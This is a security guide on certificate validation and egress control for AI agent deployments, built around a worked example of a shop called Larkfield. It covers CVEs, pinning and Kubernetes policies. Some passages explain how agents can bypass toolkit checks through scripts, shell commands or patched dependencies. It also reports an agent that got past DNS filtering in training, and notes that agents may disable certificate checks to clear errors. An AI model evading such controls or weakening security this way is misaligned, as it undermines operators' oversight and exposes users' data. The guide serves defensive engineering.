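| `ssl._create_default_https_context = ssl._create_unverified_context` | Python code | Later requests in the process that use Python's standard HTTP modules with default settings |
| `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` | Environment variable | TLS connections in every Node.js process that inherits it |
| `insecure` | `.curlrc` in the user's home directory | Every `curl` command that user runs |
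| `strict-ssl=false` | `.npmrc` in the user's home directory or the project | Package downloads with npm |

The per-request flags are the easiest to find because they appear next to the request they weaken. Rule *RQ101* in the pycharm-security editor plug-in already detects `verify=False` in httpx code.

Process-wide overrides are harder to trace, because the override may be in a dependency while the request it weakens is in the agent's own code. Environment variables don't appear in the code at all. A developer might set `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` in a container file to get past an error on a test server, and the same file might later build the production image. The variable changes only Node's default, so a Node.js toolkit can protect its own connections by explicitly setting `rejectUnauthorized: true`.

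Other variables leave validation on but change which CAs it accepts. According to Pydantic's documentation, `SSL_CERT_FILE` and `SSL_CERT_DIR` replace httpx2's usual CAs, so anyone who can set them can make the agent trust a CA of their own. Companies also use these variables legitimately to add the CA of an intercepting proxy. Setting `trust_env=False` on the client makes httpx2 ignore them along with the proxy variables, so the agent may lose its connection on a network that only allows outbound traffic through a proxy. Explicit TLS settings control which CAs the client trusts without disabling the proxy variables.

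### CVE-2026-1778: an override in the SageMaker SDK

Developers use the open-source SageMaker Python SDK to train and run machine-learning models on Amazon's SageMaker service. On 2 February 2026 Amazon published CVE-2026-1778, a flaw in how the SDK sets up models to run on Triton, Nvidia's model server. According to the official record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, versions before 3.1.1 and 2.256.0 turned off certificate validation when a program imported a Triton Python model. The SDK left encryption on, although the record's title says "TLS disabled".

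Safety's *PyPI* (2026) identifies the file as `triton/model.py` and the cause as the Python override in the table above. The override dates from when Python's standard HTTP modules began validating certificates by default, in versions 2.7.9 and 3.4.3. The developers let programs that depended on the old behaviour restore it by assigning one function to the name of another.

According to thenote.app's *Security Findings in SageMaker Python SDK*, a summary of Amazon's bulletin, someone added the line to get past certificate errors when downloading models from public sources. An attack would go like this:

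1. A team uses the SDK to deploy a model, and Triton imports `model.py` inside the container.
2. The import replaces Python's default TLS settings with ones that check nothing.
3. The same process downloads a model or a software package over HTTPS using those defaults.
4. An attacker on the network path answers with a home-made certificate and supplies an altered file.
5. The process loads the file. Some model formats can run code as they load, so the attacker may now control the container.

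Amazon's advisory, in GCVE's *GHSA-62RC-F4V9-H543* (2026), confirms that an attacker could replace models or dependencies and possibly run code in the Triton container. The official record rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the scoring system and 8.2 under version 4.0. Both scores are based on a serious effect on data integrity and none on confidentiality. That makes sense for downloads of public models, which contain little that is secret, but it may understate the risk for a container whose code also sends private data or an API key through the same standard modules.

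Nobody seems to have used the flaw in a real attack. CISA recorded "none" for exploitation on 3 February. *The Global Unverify* (CVE Reports, 2026) lists a proof of concept but labels the attack it describes hypothetical, so CISA's entry is safer to rely on.

The fix in the code shown by CVE Reports deletes the one line. Amazon recommends that anyone who relied on it to download models from an internal server with a self-signed certificate add the company's CA to the container image. This is another use of a custom trust store, and with one in place those users would never have needed the override.

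OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1886* (2026) lists every release from 1.0.0 to 2.255.0 and from 3.0 to 3.1.0 as affected. The earliest of these may be safe, because the database lists all older versions as affected when the version that introduced a flaw is unknown. Users should also upgrade past the two fixed versions, because in May AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) reported two more flaws in the same SDK, in the code that checks whether a model file is genuine.

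The override would not have affected a client that built its own TLS settings, as httpx does. So a toolkit can protect its own connections from a bad dependency, but not the dependency's connections.

### Why researchers blamed library interfaces

Programs were making similar mistakes long before agents existed. In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested whether software other than web browsers validated certificates. They chose programs that handled valuable data, such as client libraries for cloud services, shopping carts, mobile banking apps, and the SDKs that online shops use to send card details to payment companies. They tampered with DNS so that each program connected to their own attack server, which presented three certificates in turn:

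- a self-signed certificate with the correct host name
- a self-signed certificate with a wrong host name
- a genuine certificate from a trusted CA, but for an unrelated domain

A correct client refuses all three. A client that accepts a self-signed certificate isn't checking the chain, and one that accepts the genuine certificate isn't checking the host name. When a program connected anyway, the researchers studied its code or behaviour to find out why.

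Many important programs failed, including Amazon's Java library for its EC2 cloud service, payment SDKs from Amazon and PayPal, and Chase's Android banking app. The study shows that these failures existed, but it wasn't designed to estimate what share of all software had them.

The TLS libraries mostly worked correctly. Georgiev and colleagues blamed the libraries' interfaces, which gave programmers low-level options and return values instead of a simple way to request a secure connection. Their best example is cURL's `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST`, one of the two options that Emlog Pro later turned off. It looked like an on/off switch but took a number. The correct value was 2, while 1 only checked that the certificate contained some name. Programmers who wrote `true` got 1, which turned off the host name check they meant to turn on. PayPal made this mistake while repairing an SDK that had previously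 skipped all validation.

Other libraries were easy to misuse in similar ways. GnuTLS reported the error for a self-signed certificate in a separate variable, so it could still return zero, which programmers took to mean success. One Java interface silently skipped the host name check unless the program named the protocol it was using.

Daniel Stenberg, cURL's maintainer, replied on the project's mailing list that, as he understood it, the criticism of his interface rested on this single option (Stenberg, 2012). That is a fair point about cURL as a whole, but one option was enough to make the payment SDKs insecure. Later versions of cURL treat a value of 1 the same as 2, so the mistake no longer has any effect.

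Fixing a library didn't always fix the software built on it. Apache HttpClient, a Java library, gained a host name check in version 4, but several years later some widely used packages still included version 3. Application developers often didn't know their programs contained the old version. An agent toolkit with several layers of dependencies can have the same problem, so a review should cover the versions actually installed.

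Better interfaces can prevent accidents, but Georgiev and colleagues also found many developers who had turned validation off on purpose. The SageMaker override was also deliberate, and Emlog Pro's code probably was too. A safe default doesn't stop a developer who has already decided to override it. Removing the cause of the certificate error is more likely to work.

The problem also persists in mobile software. *Okara* (2026) used a language model to locate and classify faulty validation code in Android apps, and extracted 7,375 examples from 3,944 apps. In one widespread pattern, the code accepts any certificate. In others, it makes only some of the necessary checks, or weak ones, such as whether the certificate is in date or contains a certain word. Partial checks are hard to spot in a review because the code appears to validate something.

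### Where the toolkit's reach ends

The connection function protects only the requests that pass through it. An agent can open connections in several other ways:

- It runs a shell command such as `curl`, `git` or `pip`, each of which has its own certificate settings.
- It starts a local tool server.
- It writes a program and runs it.
- Another package in the agent's process makes a request with a different client.

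A toolkit can refuse shell commands that use `-k` to disable certificate verification, but an agent can write the same request in Python or put it in a script. The toolkit can also control which environment variables a subprocess receives. On Linux and macOS, the MCP SDK passes a local server only `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER`, plus any that the developer adds. A stray `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` in the agent's environment therefore doesn't reach the server.

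The same restriction also blocks useful settings. If the company's CA is configured through `SSL_CERT_FILE` or Node's equivalent, `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`, the local server won't receive that variable. Its connections may then fail with a certificate error, and the developer may turn off validation to make them work. The developer should instead pass the CA variable with the SDK's `env` option. The restriction also doesn't cover configuration files. Because the subprocess receives `HOME`, a forgotten `strict-ssl=false` in `.npmrc` still applies when `npx` downloads the server's package.

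Code in the agent's process can also change the toolkit. Python lets any imported package replace functions in another, as the SageMaker override did. Governance libraries that run in the process, such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, have the same weakness. Stopping code that deliberately bypasses the toolkit's checks requires controls outside the process, such as network rules.

Code that the agent writes is probably the most worrying case, but no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 seems to show how often language models write code that disables certificate validation. *Okara* studied existing apps without separating code written by models from code written by people, so it doesn't provide this figure.

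There are still reasons to expect the problem. Models learn from public code, which contains many examples of `verify=False`, and the official httpx2 documentation shows how to use it. Agents also try something, read the error and try again. If a download fails with `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED`, adding `verify=False` removes the error immediately, whereas finding the right CA may require access that the agent doesn't have. The developer who wrote the SageMaker override faced much the same choice.

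A toolkit can scan generated code for the settings in the table before running it. The scan will catch the obvious cases, which may well be most of them, since an agent that is only trying to finish a task has no reason to hide the setting. It will miss a setting that the program assembles while it runs, or one inside a package that the program installs. An operator who needs a guarantee should run generated code with no network access, or with access only to approved destinations.

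### Applying this to Larkfield's connections

On connection 1, to the model provider, Larkfield should pass the SDK a client with explicit TLS settings and redirects turned off. At startup, the program should also check the model's address, in case an environment variable such as `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` has changed it.

The MCP SDK's defaults suit connection 2, which goes to the courier. Larkfield only has to check that the configured address starts with `https` and that any custom client keeps certificate validation on.

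Connection 3, to the orders server, would fail the address check, because `orders.internal` is another machine. The toolkit can't fix this by itself. Somebody first has to give the server a certificate and turn on HTTPS, and those are deployment tasks. Once they have done so, Larkfield can connect with this code, where `token` is the existing access token:

```python
ctx = ssl.create_default_context(cafile="/etc/larkfield/internal-ca.pem")
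ctx.minimum_version = ssl.TLSVersion.TLSv1_3

async with httpx2.AsyncClient(
    verify=ctx,
    headers={"Authorization": f"Bearer {token}"},
    timeout=httpx2.Timeout(30.0, read=300.0),
) as http_client:
    transport = streamable_http_client(
        "https://orders.internal:8443/mcp", http_client=http_client
    )
    async with Client(transport) as client:
        tools = await client.list_tools()
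```

The first line makes the client trust only the CAs in Larkfield's own file. The second requires TLS 1.3, which is reasonable because Larkfield runs both the client and the server. Until the server supports HTTPS, the address check will stop the agent from looking up orders. If the shop can't accept that, it should record an exception for this address, with an end date, and leave the general rule in place.

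The toolkit can't control connection 4's TLS settings, but Larkfield can check that the Node.js server's launch configuration doesn't set `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED`, and search the package and its dependencies for `rejectUnauthorized: false`. Larkfield should repeat the search whenever the package changes.

Connection 5, to the supplier's agent, needs the same client settings as connection 1. An A2A client usually learns the other agent's address from an Agent Card, a short description which that agent publishes. The card could contain an `http` address even if Larkfield downloaded the card over HTTPS, so the toolkit has to check that address too.

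## Deciding whether to pin certificates

With the settings described so far, Larkfield's agent accepts a certificate for `api.model.example` from any CA in its trust store, even if the CA issued it to the wrong person. Pinning prevents this by also requiring a public key chosen in advance. However, the agent will then reject the genuine server if the server's key changes before anyone updates the pin.

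The drawbacks of pinning now usually outweigh its benefits for connections to outside services. Internal services are better candidates, though a private CA gives most of the same protection with less work.

### How the pin check works

Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, define a pin as a hash of one part of a certificate, the SubjectPublicKeyInfo (SPKI). This structure contains the public key and identifies its algorithm. The client checks pins after normal validation and before it sends any HTTP:

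1. The client validates the certificate's chain, dates and host name as usual, and closes the connection if a check fails.
2. It takes the SPKI from each certificate in the validated chain, in the standard binary encoding (DER).
3. It hashes each SPKI with SHA-256.
4. It compares the hashes with the set of pins stored for that host. One match is enough. If there is none, it closes the connection.

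If $C$ is the validated chain and $P$ is the stored set, the client continues only when

$$\{\text{SHA-256}(\text{SPKI}(c)) : c \in C\} \cap P \neq \emptyset$$

Hashing the key, and not the whole certificate, lets the server's operator renew a certificate without breaking the pin, provided the key stays the same. This command prints the pin for a certificate file:

```
openssl x509 -in server.pem -noout -pubkey \
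  | openssl pkey -pubin -outform der \
  | openssl dgst -sha256 -binary | base64
```

The client must check pins against the chain it validated, because a server can send extra certificates that play no part in validation. An attacker could add a copy of the real provider's certificate to their own chain, and a client that hashed every certificate it received would find the pinned key and accept the connection. In Python 3.13 and later, `get_verified_chain()` returns the validated chain, while `get_unverified_chain()` returns the certificates the server sent.

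Some programs turn off certificate validation and rely on the pin alone. If the pin is a CA's key, they may accept any certificate from that CA, including one for `evil.example`. A program that compares the pin only after it receives a response has already sent its access token.

### What pinning protects against

Pinning helps against two threats. A trusted CA may issue a certificate to someone who doesn't control the domain, by mistake or because an attacker tricked it. Or someone may have added an unwanted CA to the client's trust store, perhaps in a tampered container image. To exploit either one, the attacker must also get onto the network path.

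Evans and colleagues allowed browsers to skip the pin check when the certificate chain ended at a CA that the user had added. A toolkit without this exception will reject chains that end at an added CA, even when they come from a legitimate intercepting proxy. Anyone who can change the trust store can often change the pins too, so pinning helps most when different people control the pins and the trust store.

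A pin doesn't help if the attacker has stolen the server's private key, because the pin matches that key. Like TLS in general, pinning also offers little protection on a compromised client and doesn't restrict where the agent connects.

### Which key to pin

A root CA usually signs certificates for intermediate CAs, which in turn sign the servers' certificates. The client can pin a key at any of these levels:

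| Pinned key | Who could still impersonate the server | What could cause an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Server's own key | Someone who has the server's private key | Any key change, which may mean every renewal |
| Public intermediate CA | Someone who gets a false certificate from that intermediate | A renewal through another intermediate |
| Public root CA | Someone who gets a false certificate from any intermediate under that root | The service changes CA, or the CA changes root |
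| Private CA | Someone who gets a false certificate from the organisation's own CA | The organisation replaces its CA key |

Pinning an intermediate is a weaker compromise now that it is hard to predict which intermediate will sign a server's next certificate. In *Avoiding downtime*, Kozlov explains that Let's Encrypt, a free public CA, began spreading its certificates across ten intermediates in 2024. A server can therefore renew with the same CA and still get a chain that breaks the pin. Kozlov works for Cloudflare, which manages certificates for many websites.

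Root keys change much less often, so people forget that they have pinned them. Amazon Trust Services, Amazon's CA, warns that after 14 September 2027 Chrome will not trust certificates issued under Amazon Root CA 2 or 3. An agent pinned to only one of those roots would lose its connection if the service moved to another root.

For this reason, AWS's *Certificate pinning problems* advises customers who must pin a public certificate to pin all available Amazon roots. Amazon Trust Services adds that customers should pin each root's public key and not other details of its certificate, because a CA can have several certificates for the same key.

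### Why browsers dropped pinning

Evans and colleagues wrote their standard, RFC 7469, for websites. Under HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), a site sent its pins to the browser in an HTTP header, along with the number of seconds to remember them. On later visits the browser refused any connection that matched none of the pins, and the user couldn't click past the error.

The standard included some protection against mistakes. A site had to include at least one backup pin, the hash of a key outside its current chain, so that it could change keys in an emergency. The standard also suggested that browsers discard pins after about 60 days.

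Sites still misconfigured their pins. According to DigiCert, a large certificate authority, sites commonly pinned the server's own key for 60 days, and many listed no backup key. Under the standard, browsers were supposed to ignore a header without a backup pin, but they could not check whether a site still held the backup's private key. If a site lost control of its only usable key, returning visitors could be locked out until their pins expired.

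Attackers could cause the same outage deliberately. Someone with a wrongly issued certificate, or a former owner of the domain, could send pins for their own keys to a new visitor's browser. The browser would then reject the real site, and the site's operator couldn't correct the pins because the correction had to arrive over the connection the browser was refusing.

*Certificate and Public Key Pinning* reports that browsers had finished removing HPKP by 2019. Gamache and Wall wrote the guide for the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security advice.

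Some of HPKP's problems don't apply to agents. An agent's pins normally come from its code or configuration, so an attacker can't set them by intercepting a connection, and the operator can correct them through another channel. But that channel must not depend on the pins. *Enterprise Certificate Pinning might hurt your Hybrid Identity security efforts this January* (2026) warned Windows administrators that old pins could block the management service needed to remove them. An agent that downloads pin updates over a pinned connection could have the same problem.

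### The current advice against pinning

OWASP recommended pinning almost everywhere in its 2013 guidance but has since reversed its advice. Gamache and Wall now say that pinning creates more risk than reward in nearly all cases. If pinning is warranted at all, they would limit it to connections where one party controls both the client and the server. That party must also keep the pins and keys in sync in real time, or be able to force every client to upgrade.

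Their case depends on how much CAs have improved. Browser makers can remove a CA that breaks the rules, as happened to TrustCor in 2022. CAs check control of a domain from several places on the internet, so intercepting one network is less likely to fool them. Chrome, Safari and Edge also require proof that a CA has entered each public certificate in certificate transparency (CT) logs, which anyone can read, so a false certificate is hard to hide.

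This argument is somewhat weaker for agents than for browsers. Python's standard TLS module doesn't require proof of CT logging, so a false certificate that nobody logged would fail in Chrome but could work against a Python agent. Agents also keep trusting a bad CA until their trust stores are updated to remove it, which may take years in an old container image. Regular image rebuilds fix the stale trust store with less effort than pinning does.

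The large cloud providers also advise against pinning their public certificates. AWS Certificate Manager creates a new key pair at each renewal, so a pin on the server's key breaks every time. Microsoft says applications using Azure should rely on standard validation, although it accepts that pinning can be valid in some cases where an organisation controls the deployment. Before a recent change of keys, Microsoft told customers of Azure App Service, its web hosting product, to remove all certificate and chain pins.

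These companies have their own reasons to dislike pins, which generate support calls and make it harder for them to change certificates. But they also see the outages. Kozlov says that partway through July 2024, Cloudflare's customers had already reported as many pinning outages that quarter as in the last three quarters of 2023 combined. She gives no total in the text and attributes the rise partly to Cloudflare's move away from DigiCert, so the comparison doesn't show how often pinning fails in general.

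Her more useful finding is that almost none of the affected customers knew they had a pin. Amazon Trust Services had a similar experience after it began varying its issuing CAs in 2022. It told the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group of CAs and browser makers, that customers had pinned certificates they didn't control, such as the one for `s3.amazonaws.com`.

A team that takes over an agent should therefore look for existing pins. Microsoft's *What is Certificate pinning?* suggests searching the source code for certificate thumbprints (hashes of whole certificates), subject names, serial numbers and public keys.

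The same experience is a good reason for toolkit authors not to ship pins for model providers. Thousands of deployments may run old versions, and each would fail when the provider changed its key. A toolkit can offer pinning as an option and let whoever runs the deployment supply the pins.

### Shorter certificate lifetimes

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the lifetimes of public certificates. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstaining. All four voting browser makers, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, supported the change.

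CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* contains the binding schedule. The last two columns of this table show what it would mean for a client that pins each server certificate, with the number of certificates rounded up:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Certificates per service per year | Pin changes for three services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 1 | 3 |
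| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2 | 6 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 4 | 12 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 8 | 24 |

*47-Day TLS Certificates* confirms that the 200-day limit is already in force. A certificate's limit depends on its date of issue, so one issued on 14 March 2029 could be valid for 100 days, until late June. The rules recommend staying a day below each maximum, because even a fraction of a second over the limit counts as another day.

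The Forum wants shorter lifetimes because the facts in a certificate, such as who controls the domain, become less reliable with age, and because clients check expiry dates but don't reliably check revocation.

The schedule makes pinning a server certificate more work and slightly less valuable, since a wrongly issued certificate expires sooner. This reduces the risk only modestly, because such a certificate can still last 47 days and an attacker needs only seconds to steal an API key.

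The limits cover certificates for servers on the public internet. A private CA can choose its own lifetimes.

### A worked example for three services

Suppose that in mid-2029 Larkfield decides to pin the server certificates of the model provider, the courier and the supplier, on connections 1, 2 and 5. If each certificate lasts 47 days, each service needs about 8 a year ($365 / 47 \approx 7.8$), so Larkfield would need about 24 pin changes a year across the three.

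This is a minimum, because operators normally renew before the expiry date. If each service renewed with a third of the lifetime left, it would get a new certificate about every 31 days. That is about 12 certificates a year for each service, or 36 pin changes in total.

Reusing keys can reduce the number of planned pin changes. If Larkfield pins public keys and each service keeps its key for a year, all of a service's certificates that year match the same pin, so Larkfield needs only three planned changes a year. But the services decide whether to reuse their keys, and many companies require a new key for every certificate. Reuse also gives a thief longer to exploit a stolen key, because the key still works with each new certificate.

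A rollout delay can also cut agents off from the model. Suppose Larkfield distributes pins in the agent's container image, and the slowest copy of the agent takes 14 days to update. If the model provider changes its key and Larkfield releases the new pin the same day, that copy can't reach the model for two weeks. With eight key changes a year, some agents could be failing for up to 112 days of the year. Replacing the pin early doesn't help, because agents that update quickly will reject the old key while the server is still using it.

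**A backup pin** removes the gap by letting agents accept the next key before the server uses it. With a new key every 47 days, the sequence is as follows:

- Day 0: the server uses key A. Every agent accepts keys A and B.
- Day 47: the server switches to B, and no agent fails. The operator creates key C, and Larkfield releases a new list with B and C.
- Day 61: the slowest agent receives the new list.
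- Day 94: the server switches to C.

Larkfield could release the new list as late as day 80 and still be in time. That leaves 33 days for delays, or 17 if the server changes keys every 31 days.

The backup pin prevents planned outages but still requires 24 releases a year. Also changing keys only once a year reduces that to three, each of which must go out at least 14 days before the key change.

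Backup pins matter even more when someone steals a server's private key. Once the CA learns of the theft, it must revoke the certificate within 24 hours, far sooner than Larkfield can update every agent. If the agents already accept a backup key, the server can switch to it immediately. The server then has no spare until every agent has received the next pin list, so a cautious operator would keep two backup keys.

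The spare keys also need protection, preferably offline storage. An attacker who stole one and obtained a fraudulent certificate for it would pass the pin check.

All of this requires the server's operator to create keys in advance and share their hashes. A large model provider is unlikely to do that for one garden shop. The provider may also use different keys in different data centres, so a pin that Larkfield copied from one connection could fail on the next.

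### Trust on first use and the OpenClaw flaw

Whoever sets a pin has to find out the right key. The easiest method, known as trust on first use, is to connect once, save the key that the server presents, and require it from then on. If an attacker intercepts the first connection, the client saves the attacker's key.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps, had this weakness. It fetched iMessage attachments from a remote machine with SCP, a program that copies files over SSH (Positive Technologies, *PT-2026-25412 · Npm · Openclaw*, 2026).

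SSH is a separate protocol from TLS, and its servers usually have no certificate from a CA, so the client recognises a server by its public key, called a host key. OpenClaw ran SCP with the option `StrictHostKeyChecking=accept-new`. With this option, the client saves any new server's host key without asking and refuses to connect only if the key later changes.

An attacker on the network path, or one who had tampered with DNS, could answer the first connection with their own key. OpenClaw would save that key and accept the attacker's files as the user's attachments, and the agent might then act on the files' contents. Later connections to the attacker would pass the check, and connections to the genuine machine would fail.

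HPKP also relied on first use, but there the attacker needed a certificate that passed normal validation. With SSH, any key would do.

GitLab's *GHSA-2mc2-g238-722j* (2026) lists all OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.19 as affected and rates the severity at 4.3 out of 10. The moderate score seems fair because the attacker has to be in place for the first connection. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper Certificate Validation in OpenClaw* (2026) adds that only remote iMessage setups that use SCP were vulnerable and that there was no public exploit in May.

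The fix changed the option to `StrictHostKeyChecking=yes`, which makes SSH refuse any server whose key isn't already stored. It also added checks on the configured host name, since an unsafe value could change what the SCP command does.

After the upgrade, someone has to supply the correct host key. They should read it on the server itself or get it from the administrator. The `ssh-keyscan` tool fetches the key over the network, so its output alone is no safer than trust on first use. A TLS pin that a developer copies from a live connection has the same weakness. A pin for an internal server should come from the person who runs it, and a pin for a public root can come from the CA's own list, such as the one Amazon Trust Services publishes.

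### Alternatives to pinning

**A restricted trust store** contains only the CAs that a connection needs. The client's normal validation code enforces the restriction, which avoids the risk of mistakes in a custom pin check. For a public service, though, this is much like pinning roots, and connections can fail in the same way when the service moves to another CA. AWS recommends including all five of its main public roots in such a store.

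A restricted store works best with a **private CA**, which an organisation runs for its own services. Larkfield's code for connection 3 takes this approach, so the orders server can change its certificate and key every day without any change to the agent.

The organisation has to protect the private CA's key, because anyone who steals it can impersonate every service that depends on the CA. It also has to control who can request certificates. If any team in the company can get one for `orders.internal`, the private CA offers little protection against a malicious or careless colleague. When the organisation replaces the CA, agents should trust both the old and new CAs during the change, for the same reason they need a backup pin.

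**CT monitoring** alerts a domain's owner when a CA logs a new certificate for one of its names. An owner who didn't request the certificate can ask the CA to revoke it. Monitoring doesn't block an attack, so an attacker may read some traffic before anyone responds.

Larkfield should monitor the public certificate logs for its own domain. It could also monitor them for the model provider's domain, but it would struggle to tell a false certificate from an ordinary renewal. A certificate from a CA the provider has never used before might be worth asking the provider about. Certificates from Larkfield's private CA normally won't appear in the logs.

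The domain's owner can also prevent some false certificates with a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record in DNS. The record lists the CAs that may issue certificates for the domain, and some CAs let the owner restrict issuance to one customer account. Larkfield can publish a CAA record for its own domain, but it has to rely on the provider to publish one for `api.model.example`. Gamache and Wall warn clients not to check CAA records when they connect, because a certificate can still be valid after the domain's owner has switched CAs and changed the record.

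### A rule for each type of connection

Control over the server's keys, and a reliable way to update every client before they change, should decide the matter:

| Connection type | What to do | Larkfield's connections |
|---|---|---|
| Outside service with a public certificate | Validate normally and don't pin | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Internal service | Trust only the private CA | 3 |
| Partner willing to coordinate changes | Validate normally, or agree on a private CA for this connection | 5 |
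| SSH server, or TLS server with a self-signed certificate | Store the server's key or certificate before the first connection | None |

Pinning the server key on an internal connection makes sense if too many people can get certificates from the private CA and the organisation can't easily fix that. Before turning pinning on, the team needs a backup key, a way to deliver new pins that doesn't use the pinned connection, and a person responsible for updates. The team should first run the check in a mode that only logs mismatches, as HPKP allowed with its report-only header. A week of logs may reveal a second server with a different key.

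When a contract or regulator requires pinning on an outside connection, Larkfield should ask the operator which root keys it uses, pin all of them, and get a written promise of notice before any change. The notice period must be longer than the rollout delay, so seven days' notice would not be enough for agents that take 14 days to update.

For connection 5, the supplier could issue its gateway a certificate from a private CA, and Larkfield could load that CA for this connection only. If Larkfield loaded it into the shared trust store, it would also accept certificates issued by the supplier's CA for the model provider.

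## Enforcing encryption in the deployment

Shell commands, local tool servers and scripts that the agent writes can bypass the toolkit's checks. The deployment can still restrict them, because their traffic has to leave the same container and cross the same network.

We assume that Larkfield's cluster runs Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on a group of machines, called nodes. A pod is one or more containers that share a network address. A namespace is a named group of pods and settings, often for a single team or application.

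### Denying outbound traffic by default

A Kubernetes pod can normally connect to any address. An operator can restrict this with a NetworkPolicy, a list of the connections that certain pods may open or accept. Once a policy covers a pod's outbound traffic, the network drops every outbound connection that no policy allows. An operator can build the list in this order:

1. Block all outbound traffic from the agent's pods.
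2. Allow DNS lookups, but only to the cluster's own DNS server.
3. Allow each destination in the inventory, on the port it needs. For services on the internet this is normally 443.
4. Keep port 80 closed, even for approved destinations.

According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, the cluster needs a network plugin that enforces these rules. Without one, Kubernetes accepts the policy but nothing blocks the traffic.

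Closing port 80 stops most accidental plain HTTP, including when a program follows a redirect from `https` to `http`. But a port number doesn't guarantee which protocol is in use. Larkfield's orders server uses plain HTTP on port 8080, and a server could also use it on 443.

Red Hat's *Guide to Kubernetes Egress Network Policies* warns that outbound rules often break applications in unexpected ways, because it is hard to identify everything a pod connects to. Some programs fail at once when they can't reach a service, while others keep running with a feature missing. The connection log from the mapping stage is therefore the best starting point for writing the rules. The package downloads and authorization servers that an inventory easily misses will be the first to fail. Building packages into the container image is better than giving a running agent access to a public registry.

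DNS needs its own restrictions. If the pods can query only the cluster's DNS server, that server can refuse to look up outside names that aren't on the approved list. This matters even if the network would block the connection, because a program can send data out inside the names it looks up. Name filtering also needs to be backed by connection rules, because an agent can get around it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had got past DNS filtering in a training run.

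### What each kind of filter can see

Operators can filter outbound traffic by address, by the host name in the TLS handshake, or with a proxy:

| Filter | What it sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Address and port | The destination's IP address and port | Other services at the same address, and the protocol in use |
| Host name in the handshake | The name in the client's first TLS message | A false, missing or encrypted name |
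| Forward proxy or egress gateway | The destination the client asks for, and the whole of a plain HTTP request | The contents of a TLS connection, and traffic that avoids the proxy |

Address rules suit internal services, whose addresses the operator controls. Outside services change their addresses and often share them with other customers of a content-delivery network. Some network plugins accept a domain name instead of an address. Cilium, for example, sends DNS traffic through its own proxy, reads the answers and allows the addresses in them. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* states that domain-name rules have all the limits of address rules. If `api.model.example` shares an address with an attacker's site, a rule that allows `api.model.example` also allows the attacker's site.

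A firewall that reads the handshake can tell those two sites apart, as long as the client gives the true name. Cisco's *Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) Defense Strategies* notes that a client can easily fake or omit the name, so firewalls compare it with the server's certificate. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, so the firewall may have to open its own connection to the server to get it. Encrypted Client Hello makes the site harder to identify, because an observer sees only a general name that many sites may share. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Taddei and Edwards, 2026), an Internet-Draft from July 2026, discusses how this affects threat detection and content filtering on company and school networks.

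A forward proxy receives the destination's name directly, because the client must name the host when it requests a tunnel. The proxy also does the DNS lookup, so the agent's pods don't need to look up external names. The proxy can't inspect traffic inside the tunnel unless it decrypts it, so on a shared content-delivery network, a client could open a tunnel to an approved site and then request a different site through it.

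In a service mesh, the proxy at the exit is called an egress gateway, and its rules can also depend on which application is calling. Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* lists the calling application's identity, its namespace and the destination domain among the properties a rule can use. A rule could then let Larkfield's agent reach the model provider but block the shop's web server from doing so.

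Any program can ignore a proxy setting in an environment variable. Mesh settings can be just as weak. Istio, a widely used open-source service mesh, has a `REGISTRY_ONLY` option that limits pods to destinations on the mesh's list. Istio's *Security Best Practices* calls it a common misconception that this option is a security boundary. A stronger arrangement combines an egress gateway with a NetworkPolicy that lets only the gateway reach the internet, so a program that bypasses the proxy has no internet access.

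None of these filters makes a client validate certificates. If the Node.js subprocess on connection 4 has validation turned off, its traffic to `api.addresses.example` still passes every egress rule, and an attacker on the path beyond the cluster can impersonate the service.

The gateway can take over this job by opening the outside TLS connection itself. The operator then has to configure the certificate check carefully, which in Istio means setting the trusted CAs, the names to expect in the certificate and the host name to send in the handshake. The gateway also handles every request unencrypted, which has the same consequences as using any other decrypting proxy.

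### How a mesh encrypts internal traffic

Internal services often use plain HTTP because adding certificates to each one is tedious. A service mesh does it for them. In Istio's older design, each pod contains its own proxy, called a sidecar. In the newer ambient mode, all the pods on a node share one proxy, the ztunnel. If Larkfield used ambient mode, a call to the orders server would work like this:

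1. The agent opens an ordinary HTTP connection to the orders server.
2. The ztunnel on the agent's node intercepts the connection and finds that the server is also in the mesh.
3. It opens an mTLS connection on port 15008, using the agent's certificate. The ztunnel at the other end uses the orders server's certificate.
4. The receiving ztunnel checks whether the agent may call this server. If so, it passes the request on to the server's usual port.

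Neither program needs changes. Istio's *Ambient data plane* explains that the ztunnel holds one certificate for each service account on its node and renews each one before it expires. A service account is the identity a Kubernetes pod runs under. Pods that share an account are indistinguishable to the mesh, so the agent should have its own account.

A ztunnel holds the certificates of several workloads, which makes it a valuable target. Istio's CA limits the damage by refusing a ztunnel's request for the identity of any workload that isn't running on its node. An attacker who takes over a node can still impersonate every workload on it, which is a good reason to keep an agent that runs code it writes on separate nodes from services like the orders server.

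Sidecars have a different weakness. A sidecar shares a network namespace with the program it serves, and that program may be able to remove the rules that redirect traffic or replace the proxy. Istio does promise that a client can't bypass another pod's sidecar. That protects the orders server from the agent but doesn't control where the agent sends its own traffic, which matters when the agent can run shell commands.

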